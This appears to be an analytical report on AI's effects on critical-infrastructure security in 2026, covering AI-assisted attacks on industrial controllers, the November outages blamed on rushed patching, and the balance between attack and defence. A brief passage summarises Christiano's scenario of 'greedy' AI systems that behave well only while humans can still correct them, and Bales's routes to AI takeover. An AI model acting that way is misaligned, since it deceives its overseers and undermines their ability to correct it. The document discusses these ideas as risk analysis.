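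In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unnamed attackers were looking for Siemens programmable logic controllers that their owners had left reachable from the internet. These small industrial computers open valves, start motors and run production lines. According to the agencies' advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers used AI to write programs that could read and change a controller's memory, and disguised them as ordinary monitoring software. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

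According to the agencies, AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such tools. The attackers could also revise them quickly when a defence blocked them. But they relied on familiar weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities, outdated software and controllers still using default login settings. The agencies judged that the attackers were likely studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later, but reported no disruption so far. They did not say how many sites were affected or how they knew that AI had written the programs. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers want to use AI against physical equipment, but not of how much damage they could do with it.

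The August advisory came during a summer of frequent attacks of this kind. Khaleej Times reports that on 22 July the US government warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting controllers made by Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, and that on 30 July CISA reported a significant increase in the targeting of such devices. These attacks should not all be counted as AI-enabled. The advisory does not mention the July incidents at water systems, and it describes the AI-assisted activity against Siemens equipment as one part of a wider threat.

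Small utilities may find it hard to follow the agencies' advice, which includes listing every controller, updating its software, separating it from the office network and watching its traffic for anything odd. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, says a water utility may have one IT person responsible for everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Watters sells security products, but his description fits many trailing-edge organisations, which were previously not worth a skilled attacker's time.

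Two other cases involve state-linked groups. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports CrowdStrike's claim that Vapor Panda, a group linked to China, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The article does not specify how many of the attacks succeeded or how much of the work the agents did. Ukrainian authorities found malware called LameHug, which they linked to the Russian group APT28. Once on a victim's computer, it used a language model to generate the commands it ran, so its makers did not have to write them all in advance.

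In the cases detailed enough to judge, AI mainly saved attackers labour by searching, writing code and interpreting unfamiliar systems, while people chose the goal. No public account describes an attack in which AI helped people stop a public service for long. But these accounts cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and AI companies can detect misuse of their own services much more easily than misuse of open-weight models, which run on users' own computers.

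### The British forecast to 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review with a forecast for the next two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the centre thinks it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against British infrastructure, such as power stations, airports and hospitals, by 2028. The phrase has a set meaning. British intelligence analysts use a shared scale of probability, to which the NCSC's 2024 assessment of AI also refers:

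| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Accounts of the forecast differ slightly. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, says such an attack is likely, while Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* and Infosecurity Magazine both say "highly likely". The Eastern Eye article adds that the centre also considers it highly likely that Russia and China will use AI more routinely in their cyber operations by then. According to RUSI, the centre had also judged that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale across infrastructure.

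The forecast about ransomware is less alarming than it sounds, because it would come true even if only one gang used AI-powered malware against one hospital and the hospital recovered the next day. It gives no probability that essential services will fail for weeks, so headlines about crippled power stations go well beyond it. The forecast about old technology is more worrying because attacks "at scale" could hit many organisations together, although NCSC is less sure of it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

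The centre also pointed to recent attacks on supermarket refrigeration as a warning about connected equipment. In October 2026, hackers tampered with refrigeration controls at French supermarkets and heated some units to more than 50°C, so the shops had to throw food away. Eastern Eye reports a second wave of suspected attacks in several European countries in November. These attacks show that a break-in can have physical effects in many places, but nobody has attributed them to AI. The hackers got in using default passwords that the equipment's owners had never changed.

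### Does talk of catastrophe distract from ordinary attacks?

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, objects that talk of autonomous AI catastrophe draws attention away from the ordinary attacks that infrastructure already faces. His company's investigation in Monterrey gives him some support, because a password was enough to keep the attacker's powerful AI out of the control systems.

Lee has a financial interest in this view, since his company sells protection against ordinary industrial attacks, but the British figures also support it. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in internet-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of genuine accounts, and weaknesses in remote access. A utility would be making a bad choice if it spent its budget preparing for a superhuman attacker and left its default passwords in place.

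Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, largely agrees about the causes. At the launch of the annual review, he said the danger has grown because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", Infosecurity Magazine reports. This is also the best reply to Lee, because even if each attack stays ordinary, a country's ability to cope depends on how many there are.

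ITPro reports that the centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its help and 80 were nationally significant. That is about three nationally significant incidents every two weeks. If AI multiplied them by ten, even without making any of them worse or creating new kinds of attack, there would be more than two a day. The centre could not give each the attention it gives now, and private repair firms would also run short of staff. Victims would stay offline longer because they would all be waiting for the same experts. Nobody knows whether AI will increase attacks that much.

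The reply is stronger for misuse than for the takeover scenarios that Lee seems to have most in mind. Someone could accept all of it and still think that boards and ministers should hear less about AI systems acting on their own. But warnings about AI do not have to compete with basic security. Horne used his warning to criticise organisations for keeping obsolete systems running "for just one more year", and most of what the US agencies recommended in August would also stop an attacker without AI. The two priorities differ when an organisation has done the basic work and AI finds a flaw that nobody knew about. Changing passwords would not help then, and patching would help only once a fix existed. Recent flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, have made this problem pressing.

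## Widespread failure without an attacker

Essential services can also fail when nobody is attacking them, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. AI could make these failures larger if organisations hand more of their work to automated systems that share the same weaknesses. It could also make them more frequent, because the flaws that AI finds need fixes, and fixes sometimes break things. The risk from automation is still mostly theoretical. But in November 2026 a string of outages hit the United States within six days, and some politicians and security specialists said the cause was hasty fixes to flaws that AI had found.

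### Automated systems that fail together

In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow decline, in which AI gets better at achieving whatever people can measure at the expense of what they want, and a sudden breakdown, which he called a "correlated automation failure". He doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

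In this scenario, people fix the small problems that automated systems cause, so medium-sized failures don't happen. They keep automating more work until they could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates conditions unlike any in the systems' training. Some systems behave badly, which makes conditions stranger for the others, and the failures spread. People have to keep relying on the systems throughout because they no longer have another way to do the work.

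For example, suppose 20 electricity companies use the same AI model to decide how much reserve power to buy. If a cold spell lasts longer than any in the model's training data, the model may underestimate demand for all 20. They would then run short on the same evening, and none would have spare power to sell to the others. If each company had used a different forecasting method, some would probably have bought more than they needed.

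Christiano's own version includes something like an attacker. He expected training to produce some "greedy" systems that try to expand their influence and have a reason to behave well only while people can still correct them, so his scenario is partly a form of loss of control. Ordinary errors could set off the same spread of failures. Without greedy systems, though, nothing would obstruct repairs, and the damage would depend mainly on whether staff could still run the service by hand.

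### Small failures that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that a catastrophe could also build up gradually, unlike Christiano's breakdown, which is one large event. In what she calls accumulative risk, smaller harms of the kind usually discussed as ethical or social problems add up until they pass a critical threshold. She contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom an existential catastrophe has to be a single decisive moment.

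A queue for repairs shows how a threshold like this could arise in infrastructure. Suppose one specialist team serves a region and takes two days on average to restore a failed system, so it can fix 0.5 systems a day. If failures and repair times vary randomly, a standard formula gives the average time a system stays down as 1 ÷ (repairs per day − failures per day):

| Failures | Calculation | Average time down |
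|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) | 2.5 days |
| One every 5 days | 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.2) | 3.3 days |
| One every 2.5 days | 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.4) | 10 days |
| One every 2 days | 1 ÷ (0.5 − 0.5) | No limit: the queue keeps growing |

Doubling the failure rate from one every 10 days to one every 5 hardly lengthens outages. Doubling it again, to one every 2.5 days, makes each outage three times as long, even though no single repair has become harder. Real teams can work overtime or borrow staff from elsewhere, which lets them handle more failures before outages get much longer, but borrowing doesn't help much if every region is struggling with its own failures.

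In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) gives a fuller account of how one harm might worsen another. In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. The harms include cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment and accidents.

Bales thinks accidents in AI-run infrastructure could cause blackouts and shut down hospitals. Accidents happen without AI too, so he has to explain why AI would increase the harm. One possibility is that AI makes more mistakes than people at some tasks, but companies use it anyway because it is cheap. Another is that AI makes fewer mistakes but runs large, interconnected systems, where one mistake can bring down the whole system.

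The interaction comes mainly from a loss of capacity to respond. Money, experts and officials' attention spent on one crisis are not available for the next. Bales gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left Britain's health services with little spare capacity. He adds that a run of disasters can wear people down until they stop trying to fix things, and that the rich may have little reason to help if they can pay for private hospitals when public ones close.

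Bales's model gives only limited support to fears about infrastructure, though. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and he deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders more than attackers. The three routes he describes from crisis to existential catastrophe are extreme concentration of power, a gradual handover of society's decisions to AI, and an AI takeover. Outages matter in his model because they weaken a society that has other problems to deal with, but a long blackout is not itself one of the routes.

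Failures can also make a society more resilient. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. Operators learn from accidents too. CrowdStrike, for example, responded to its own by promising to release its detection rules in stages. Harms would therefore accumulate only if they arrived faster than institutions could recover and learn from them.

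### Fixes that break things

Faulty software fixes are a more immediate concern because the number of fixes has risen sharply. Microsoft issues most of its security fixes in a monthly update. The October figures below come from the Wall Street Journal, as reported in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the November figures come from the security firm Qualys, as reported by The Straits Times.

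| Monthly update | Flaws fixed in 2026 | Flaws fixed a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | About 1,400, a record | About 170 | About 8 times |
| November | More than 1,200 | Just over 60 (implied by the increase) | Nearly 20 times |

November's increase looks more dramatic only because November 2025 was a quiet month. The number of fixes actually fell slightly between the two updates.

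Urgency adds to the risk, because attackers also have AI tools and may break in while an operator spends a month testing a fix. Yuval Itzchakov, who co-founded a company that sells automated security testing, told The Straits Times that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. These patches tend to change software that many other programs rely on, such as the kernel, the central part of an operating system, so a mistake can stop programs that had no flaw of their own.

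Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one fix in 10,000 causes a serious failure somewhere. The chance of at least one such failure in a month is then 1.7% with 170 fixes and 13% with 1,400. If hurried testing doubles the share of bad fixes, the chance with 1,400 rises to 24%. Fixes can also interfere with each other, and 1,400 fixes can form 68 times as many pairs as 170 can, although most pairs involve unrelated programs.

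This probably overstates the danger to any one organisation, since nobody runs every Microsoft product. Many of the fixes may not be urgent, either. *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of 89,849 published CVEs from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But in the same count, the number of flaws most in need of urgent patching, meaning those that attackers were known or likely to exploit, grew little. An operator that could reliably identify these flaws could test the other fixes at its usual pace.

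It is also uncertain how much of the increase is due to AI. Bressers, of VulnCheck, says AI caused most of it. But CVE records don't indicate whether AI found a flaw, and IBM warned that its own figures, which show a similar surge, don't establish the cause.

Operators who cannot patch may have to cause an outage themselves. When American agencies warned about the PHP flaws on 21 October, they told organisations that could not install the fixes to take the affected systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. A public service could then have to choose between interrupting its work and risking a break-in.

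### Six days in November 2026

The outages that brought this problem to public attention began on Thursday 12 November.

| Date | What failed | How long | Scale | Cause its operator gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft 365 | 23 hours 50 minutes | More than 70 countries | A bug in a July update, triggered by extra traffic while some servers were offline |
| 13 Nov | US air traffic control network | About 4 hours 45 minutes | 17 of 22 regional control centres; about 12,462 flights cancelled that day, not all because of the fault | Network equipment that flooded the system with messages during maintenance |
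| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | From the morning until about 6:30 pm Eastern time | Number of customers not published; some payments at other banks also slowed | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| 17 Nov | Apple online services | About 4½ hours for iCloud sign-in | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare also down; number of customers not published | An internal update |
| 17 Nov | The NSA's classified network | Not published; reportedly back by the next day | Headquarters closed to most staff | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; a security patch, according to the Director of National Intelligence |

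Microsoft published the most detailed explanation. In July it had begun installing a fix on its gateway servers, the machines that connect users to services such as email. The fix contained a bug that could make a server freeze under certain loads. Microsoft's tests missed the bug because they used different traffic and less powerful machines. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*, the fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible problems.

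About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams, a chat and meeting service, switched to the gateway that also handled email. This was a routine precaution, but it added traffic while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. As American offices reached their busiest hours, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems sent the traffic to the remaining servers, which froze too, and in less than two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Barriers meant to contain such a failure did not work. Engineers could not repair the servers quickly because each one they brought back faced so much waiting traffic that it froze again.

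IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, family doctors' practices and community health services. Some operations did not go ahead, some staff went back to paper records, and the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including those for suspected cancer. It also disrupted courts in Singapore and the Philippines and a computer service that Japanese government employees use daily. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Emails arrived late, but Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that none were lost.

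On the Friday afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States, in the longest nationwide halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the agency's telecommunications, had been replacing an old copper connection with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that equipment there and in Amarillo, Texas, began flooding the network with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made radio and radar unreliable. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and critical medical, police and military flights continued.

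The cause became clearer at the end of the month, when L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible and a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, put more emphasis on the technician's actions. According to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), he told Congress on 1 December that a first attempt at the installation had failed on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, and he forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals through a backup line. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris the next day, and that his department had asked its inspector general to investigate the company.

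JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had an outage the following Monday. IBTimes UK's *Chase Bank Outage* found that customers of other banks had mostly noticed delays in payments to or from Chase, although social media posts claimed that four big banks had gone down at once. Wells Fargo's website, however, had reportedly displayed a notice that online banking was unavailable. A computer failure at United Airlines delayed departing flights for more than 90 minutes the same day, according to CityNews' *Apple joins a parade of technology hiccups in recent days* (2026).

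Apple's services failed on Tuesday. Many customers also complained about Apple Pay, but Apple's public records did not list a separate failure of the payment service, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay*. Apple blamed an internal update but did not disclose which system it had updated.

The NSA's network for storing and sharing classified information also went down on Tuesday. The agency described this as a "temporary degradation" and said its most important work continued. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* relays CNN's report that the agency first told staff to arrive at staggered times, then told them to return to normal, and finally closed its headquarters to most of them that night. A former senior official told CNN that the failure could affect analysis and called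 it "alarming, but likely not crippling".

### Did rushed patching cause the outages?

The broadest claim comes from *The Washington Sun*. Three unnamed people told the newspaper that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that hurried fixes for AI-found flaws caused the week's outages. Stanciuc notes that her own outlet had not verified this. Even if the account is accurate, bank executives would know about their own systems but not necessarily about the FAA's or Microsoft's.

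Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also said publicly that AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch many at once, which strained systems that could not cope with so much change. He gave no evidence about individual outages. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said that installing several patches together could cause outages and, referring to the NSA, "I suspect that is what occurred here".

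The Trump administration said the events were not connected. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence whatsoever" of a connection, Lichtenberg reports, but he also said patching can briefly disrupt a company's systems. Mother Jones names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, among those who suspect a common cause. But when a congressman pressed him, Clayton said "we have no indication that these events are related", according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*.

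Part of this disagreement is about what "connected" means. Outages can be unconnected in the sense that no attacker or single fault caused them all, but still share a background cause, such as pressure to patch quickly. Whether these outages shared one depends on the details of each.

The evidence for rushed patching is good in the NSA's case. Clayton said on television that some systems had failed to restart properly after the agency installed fixes for the PHP flaws, which AI had helped to find. In its statement, the agency mentioned only maintenance, which is vaguer but doesn't contradict him. Mother Jones noted at the time that this was the only one of the outages that anyone had explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

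Microsoft's July bug came from a fix that had not been rushed. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive saying the update had gone through the company's safe deployment process over several weeks. Microsoft also said the outage was not related to AI, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says the company's later report ruled out AI tools as a cause. Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells AI products, but its account is detailed and does not involve an urgent security patch.

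**The FAA.** Neither L3Harris nor Bedford has described a security flaw. The copper line needed replacing because it was due to be discontinued, and L3Harris had done similar work thousands of times. L3Harris and Bedford disagree about how much the routers and the technician were each to blame, but neither account supports Warner's explanation.

**JPMorgan Chase and Apple.** Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports an FBI official's statement that the bank's trouble began with a software release that morning. That release and Apple's internal update might have contained urgent security fixes, but neither company has said so. Chase described an isolated bug, which could also have been an ordinary programming mistake.

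There is good evidence that rushed patching caused one of the five outages, and good evidence that it did not cause the two that did the most visible damage. Patching might still have contributed indirectly, for instance if engineers were too busy patching to check other changes properly, but none of the published accounts mentions this.

The timing of these outages is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. After email failed worldwide and the FAA grounded the country's flights, journalists were looking for further outages. A slow day at one bank or a few hours of trouble at Apple might have attracted much less attention in another month.

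### How severe such a failure could become

AI did not cause Microsoft's outage, but the outage spread in a way similar to what Christiano described. An automated system ran into conditions its makers had not tested, and other automated systems responded in ways that normally help but this time made the failure worse. The outage ended within a day because engineers understood the servers well enough to repair them, and in the meantime hospitals could do some of their work on paper. If AI systems ran the servers and hospital staff had forgotten how to work without them, the same kind of fault could last much longer.

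The November outages provide little evidence that one failure makes another worse. Microsoft's outage ended more than four hours before the FAA's trouble began, and there are no reports that one outage delayed the repair of another. A harder test would be a fault in the phone network or the power supply while engineers were still restoring hospital systems.

A bad fix is generally easier to recover from than an attack, as the CrowdStrike outage suggested. But operators usually recover by removing the fix, which brings back the flaw. If attackers were already using that flaw, operators might have to choose between a service that didn't work and one that was open to intruders.

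The worst case would probably be an urgent fix that left equipment used by many power or water companies unable to restart. Technicians might then have to visit every site, as they did after the CrowdStrike crash, but fewer people would know the equipment. Releasing fixes in stages would limit the number of sites affected, although the last sites to receive them would stay vulnerable for longer. Companies with working spares or manual controls could keep operating during repairs. Essential services could stay down for weeks across a large area only if the same fix also disabled the backups, or if the failures outnumbered the people able to repair them.

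## The case that AI will favour defenders

Installing fixes for so many flaws in 2026 strained organisations, but each fix also closed a hole that an attacker could have used. Some researchers therefore expect AI to make software safer eventually. They disagree with the pessimists about the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Almost everyone agrees that AI will make attackers stronger, but they disagree about whether it will strengthen defenders more, which defenders will benefit, and how long this will take.

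### Advantages of owning the code

The owner of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's AI found a flaw that human reviewers had missed, in time for it to be fixed before release. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google had found 401 of the 433 itself.

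Searching for flaws has also become cheap. When Microsoft tested an AI tool on the core of the Linux operating system, verifying each suspected flaw took 22 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, according to *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November 2026 editorial in the Times Leader. The editorial treats the large number of discoveries as "cause for guarded optimism" because many of the flaws such tools find have been there for years.

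In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that once a defender has patched a flaw, no attacker can use it against the patched program again. One fix also protects everyone who installs it, so defenders who use the same software can share the cost of finding its flaws, even though sharing software also makes their systems fail together. Attackers can spread their costs too, because an exploit for a popular program works against many targets.

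Schneier expects new software to benefit most. If AI checks code as people write it, programs could go on sale without easily found flaws. People may also have AI write small programs for a single task and then delete them, which would leave attackers little to study. His most ambitious idea is a "self-healing network", in which AI agents continuously find and repair flaws in an organisation's software without waiting for the company that made it.

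He presents this as speculation and lists five unknowns:

- how well AI finds flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret
- how much better it will get at writing secure code
- how fast it can produce reliable fixes, and how fast customers can install them
- how many flaws there are, and how hard the subtle ones are to find
- whether attackers can manipulate the defensive AI itself

In an earlier essay on Schneier on Security, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron were more pessimistic about the near term. They warned that attacks could outpace people's ability to handle them, and asked who would be liable if customers patched a product without its maker's approval. The outages of 2024 and 2026 make that question more pressing, because a network that repairs itself within minutes leaves little time to detect a faulty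 repair.

Anthropic made a similar long-run prediction when it announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. It compared AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual input until something breaks. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but they later became a standard tool for defenders. Anthropic expected AI to follow the same pattern because defenders can use it to fix flaws before software ships, but warned that the transition could be rough. Anthropic sells these AI tools, so it has a financial interest in this view.

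The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the balance in their favour, since they can probe their own systems before an attacker does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, which changes society over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. They doubt that anyone can keep capable models away from attackers for long, and would rather make society more resilient. But their argument relies partly on slow adoption, which also holds defenders back. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a new technology will take just as long to adopt AI defences, while a criminal gang can move faster because it has no procurement process.

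Defenders have recovered from a bad period before. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes the worms of the early 2000s, which spread easily because nearly all computers had the same flaws. One of them, SQL Slammer, scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes. Under pressure from customers and policymakers, Microsoft halted work on new Windows features for two months and retrained its staff to write secure software. Vulnerabilities that widespread then became less common. But the recovery came late and at great expense. Healey, who led a bank's response to several of the worms, cites an estimate that the worms had cost over $250 billion by 2004.

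### Why attackers may gain first

In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the governance of AI, asked how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment helps the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

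An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the defender has to look for all of them. When both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, and the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. But a program that does not change has a finite number of flaws, and a defender who searches hard enough can find almost all of them.

A made-up example shows how better tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes everything it finds before the attacker can use it. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 1,000 × p × (1 − p) on average. If better tools raise p from 0.1 to 0.5, the average number of usable flaws rises from 90 to 250. It falls back to 90 if p reaches 0.9, and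 to about 10 if p reaches 0.99.

The same AI progress could make software more dangerous for some years and then much safer. Nobody knows whether today's software has already passed the point of greatest danger. Even ten usable flaws might be enough for a determined attacker, although some attacks, such as the Stuxnet worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, needed several exploits at once.

The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whichever side searches first. If the defender searches first, a correlation of 0.8 between the two sides' discoveries cuts the number of usable flaws at p = 0.5 from 250 to 50. If the attacker searches first, it can use everything it finds until the fixes arrive. This is the main argument for giving defenders a new model early.

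It also assumes that the program never changes. If developers add 200 new flaws a year and both sides find 90% of them, the attacker gains 18 flaws a year that the defender missed, however well the defender has cleaned up the old code. AI could raise the number of new flaws by making code easier to write, because developers may write more of it, even if each line has fewer flaws on average. Fixes can also introduce new flaws.

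The assumption that matters most for infrastructure is that owners install every fix. If an organisation installs only a share u of the fixes, the attacker has 1,000 × p × (1 − u × p) usable flaws there:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | All fixes installed | 90% installed | Half installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 171 | 495 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 108 | 500 |

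An organisation that installs half of the fixes or fewer never reaches the second stage, so every improvement in the search for flaws leaves it worse off, however good the defenders' tools become. In practice it could be even worse off, because publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw it repairs.

### What the count of flaws measures

The optimists' case depends partly on how one interprets the number of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) reported in 2026. The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 100,928 by 21 November, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) had predicted a median of only about 59,000 in its yearly forecast, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward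 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST had raised its forecast only to about 66,000 by June.

A CVE count is a poor measure of danger, partly because changes in record-keeping can raise it. GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old records to the catalogue. According to the scoreboard Zero Day Clock, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the total even if software has not changed. In 2024 the Linux project began assigning numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that many open-source projects are receiving sustained attention for the first time.

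The count also goes up when Google finds and repairs a flaw in Chrome, even though the repair makes users safer. A flaw in an obscure program counts as much as one in Windows. The catalogue leaves out flaws that attackers keep secret and most flaws in programs that AI writes for a single user. Help Net Security warns that a dip in the count may only mean that the people who process the reports were on holiday.

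Severity scores do not solve this problem. The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth said in November that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws had tripled. Lichtenberg could not check her claim because his datasets did not separate flaws by severity. Epoch AI's data do, and she was nearly right. There were 45,506 such flaws between January and October 2026, about 2.8 times as many as in the same months of 2025, while the total number of flaws grew by a factor of about 2.3. But a severity score estimates how much harm a flaw could do if exploited, not whether anyone will exploit it. VulnCheck's decoy computers recorded attackers using 127 flaws to look for passwords and access keys. Medium-severity flaws made up 6% of those flaws but accounted for 23% of the attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026).

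### How many flaws attackers use

The number of flaws that attackers exploit is a better guide, although published counts differ widely. The largest comes from VulnCheck, reported in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026), and the smallest comes from Google's threat researchers, reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*.

| Whose count | What it includes | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws |
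|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's catalogue | Flaws added to its list of exploited ones | January to mid-November | 1,363 |
| VulnCheck's decoys | Exploited flaws that its decoy network tracked | January to November | 694 |
| Zero Day Clock | Flaws that any of several catalogues listed for the first time | January to August | 674 |
| Google | Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period | January to August | 141 |

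Dividing VulnCheck's 1,363 by this year's total of CVEs gives only a rough percentage, because a flaw added to the list in 2026 may have received its CVE number in an earlier year. CyberScoop reports a cleaner figure for 2025, when attackers exploited 422 of more than 40,000 newly published flaws, or about 1%. Microsoft found that attackers had used about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 flaws since 1999, or 0.5%, according to Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control*.

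Only a small percentage of disclosed flaws are exploited, which helps a defender who can tell which flaws matter. Attackers' choices are also fairly predictable. Flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server make up 20% of all those disclosed but 37% of those exploited. Still, even one exploited flaw can do a lot of harm, since the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks both used the same exploit.

Whether exploitation is increasing matters more than the share of known flaws that are exploited. In July, Business Standard found no rise in the US government's list of exploited flaws, and Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro said the numbers did not support "the doom and gloom prophets". The number of flaws that most urgently need patching has also grown little. Google, however, counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate rose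 by about two thirds. VulnCheck says the exploited share has stayed at around 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so a steady share means twice as many exploited flaws. Together, the counts suggest that exploitation is probably rising, though no faster than discovery. That is better than many people feared in the spring, but it doesn't show that defenders are winning.

### How quickly attackers use them

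Published estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation differ even more. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, and Clubic reports that it has fallen further since the summer. The security firm Recorded Future says the average fell from 72 hours to 24. Healey gives three hours, compared with ten months five years ago. Perlroth gave a mean of minus seven days, meaning attackers typically strike before a fix exists.

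These figures cannot all describe the same set of flaws, but they conflict less than they seem to. A median of 80 days is compatible with some very fast attacks, and VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 23.4% of the flaws within 24 hours of publication. A few extreme cases can also make a mean negative. For example, if attackers first exploit nine flaws ten days after publication and one flaw 160 days before it, the median is ten days but the mean is minus seven.

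All the figures that compare two years show the time getting shorter, and owners are much slower than the fastest attackers. According to the Microsoft data in Cybernews, owners take a median of around two weeks to patch Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers. Network appliances, such as the devices that connect an office to the internet, can go unpatched for more than a year.

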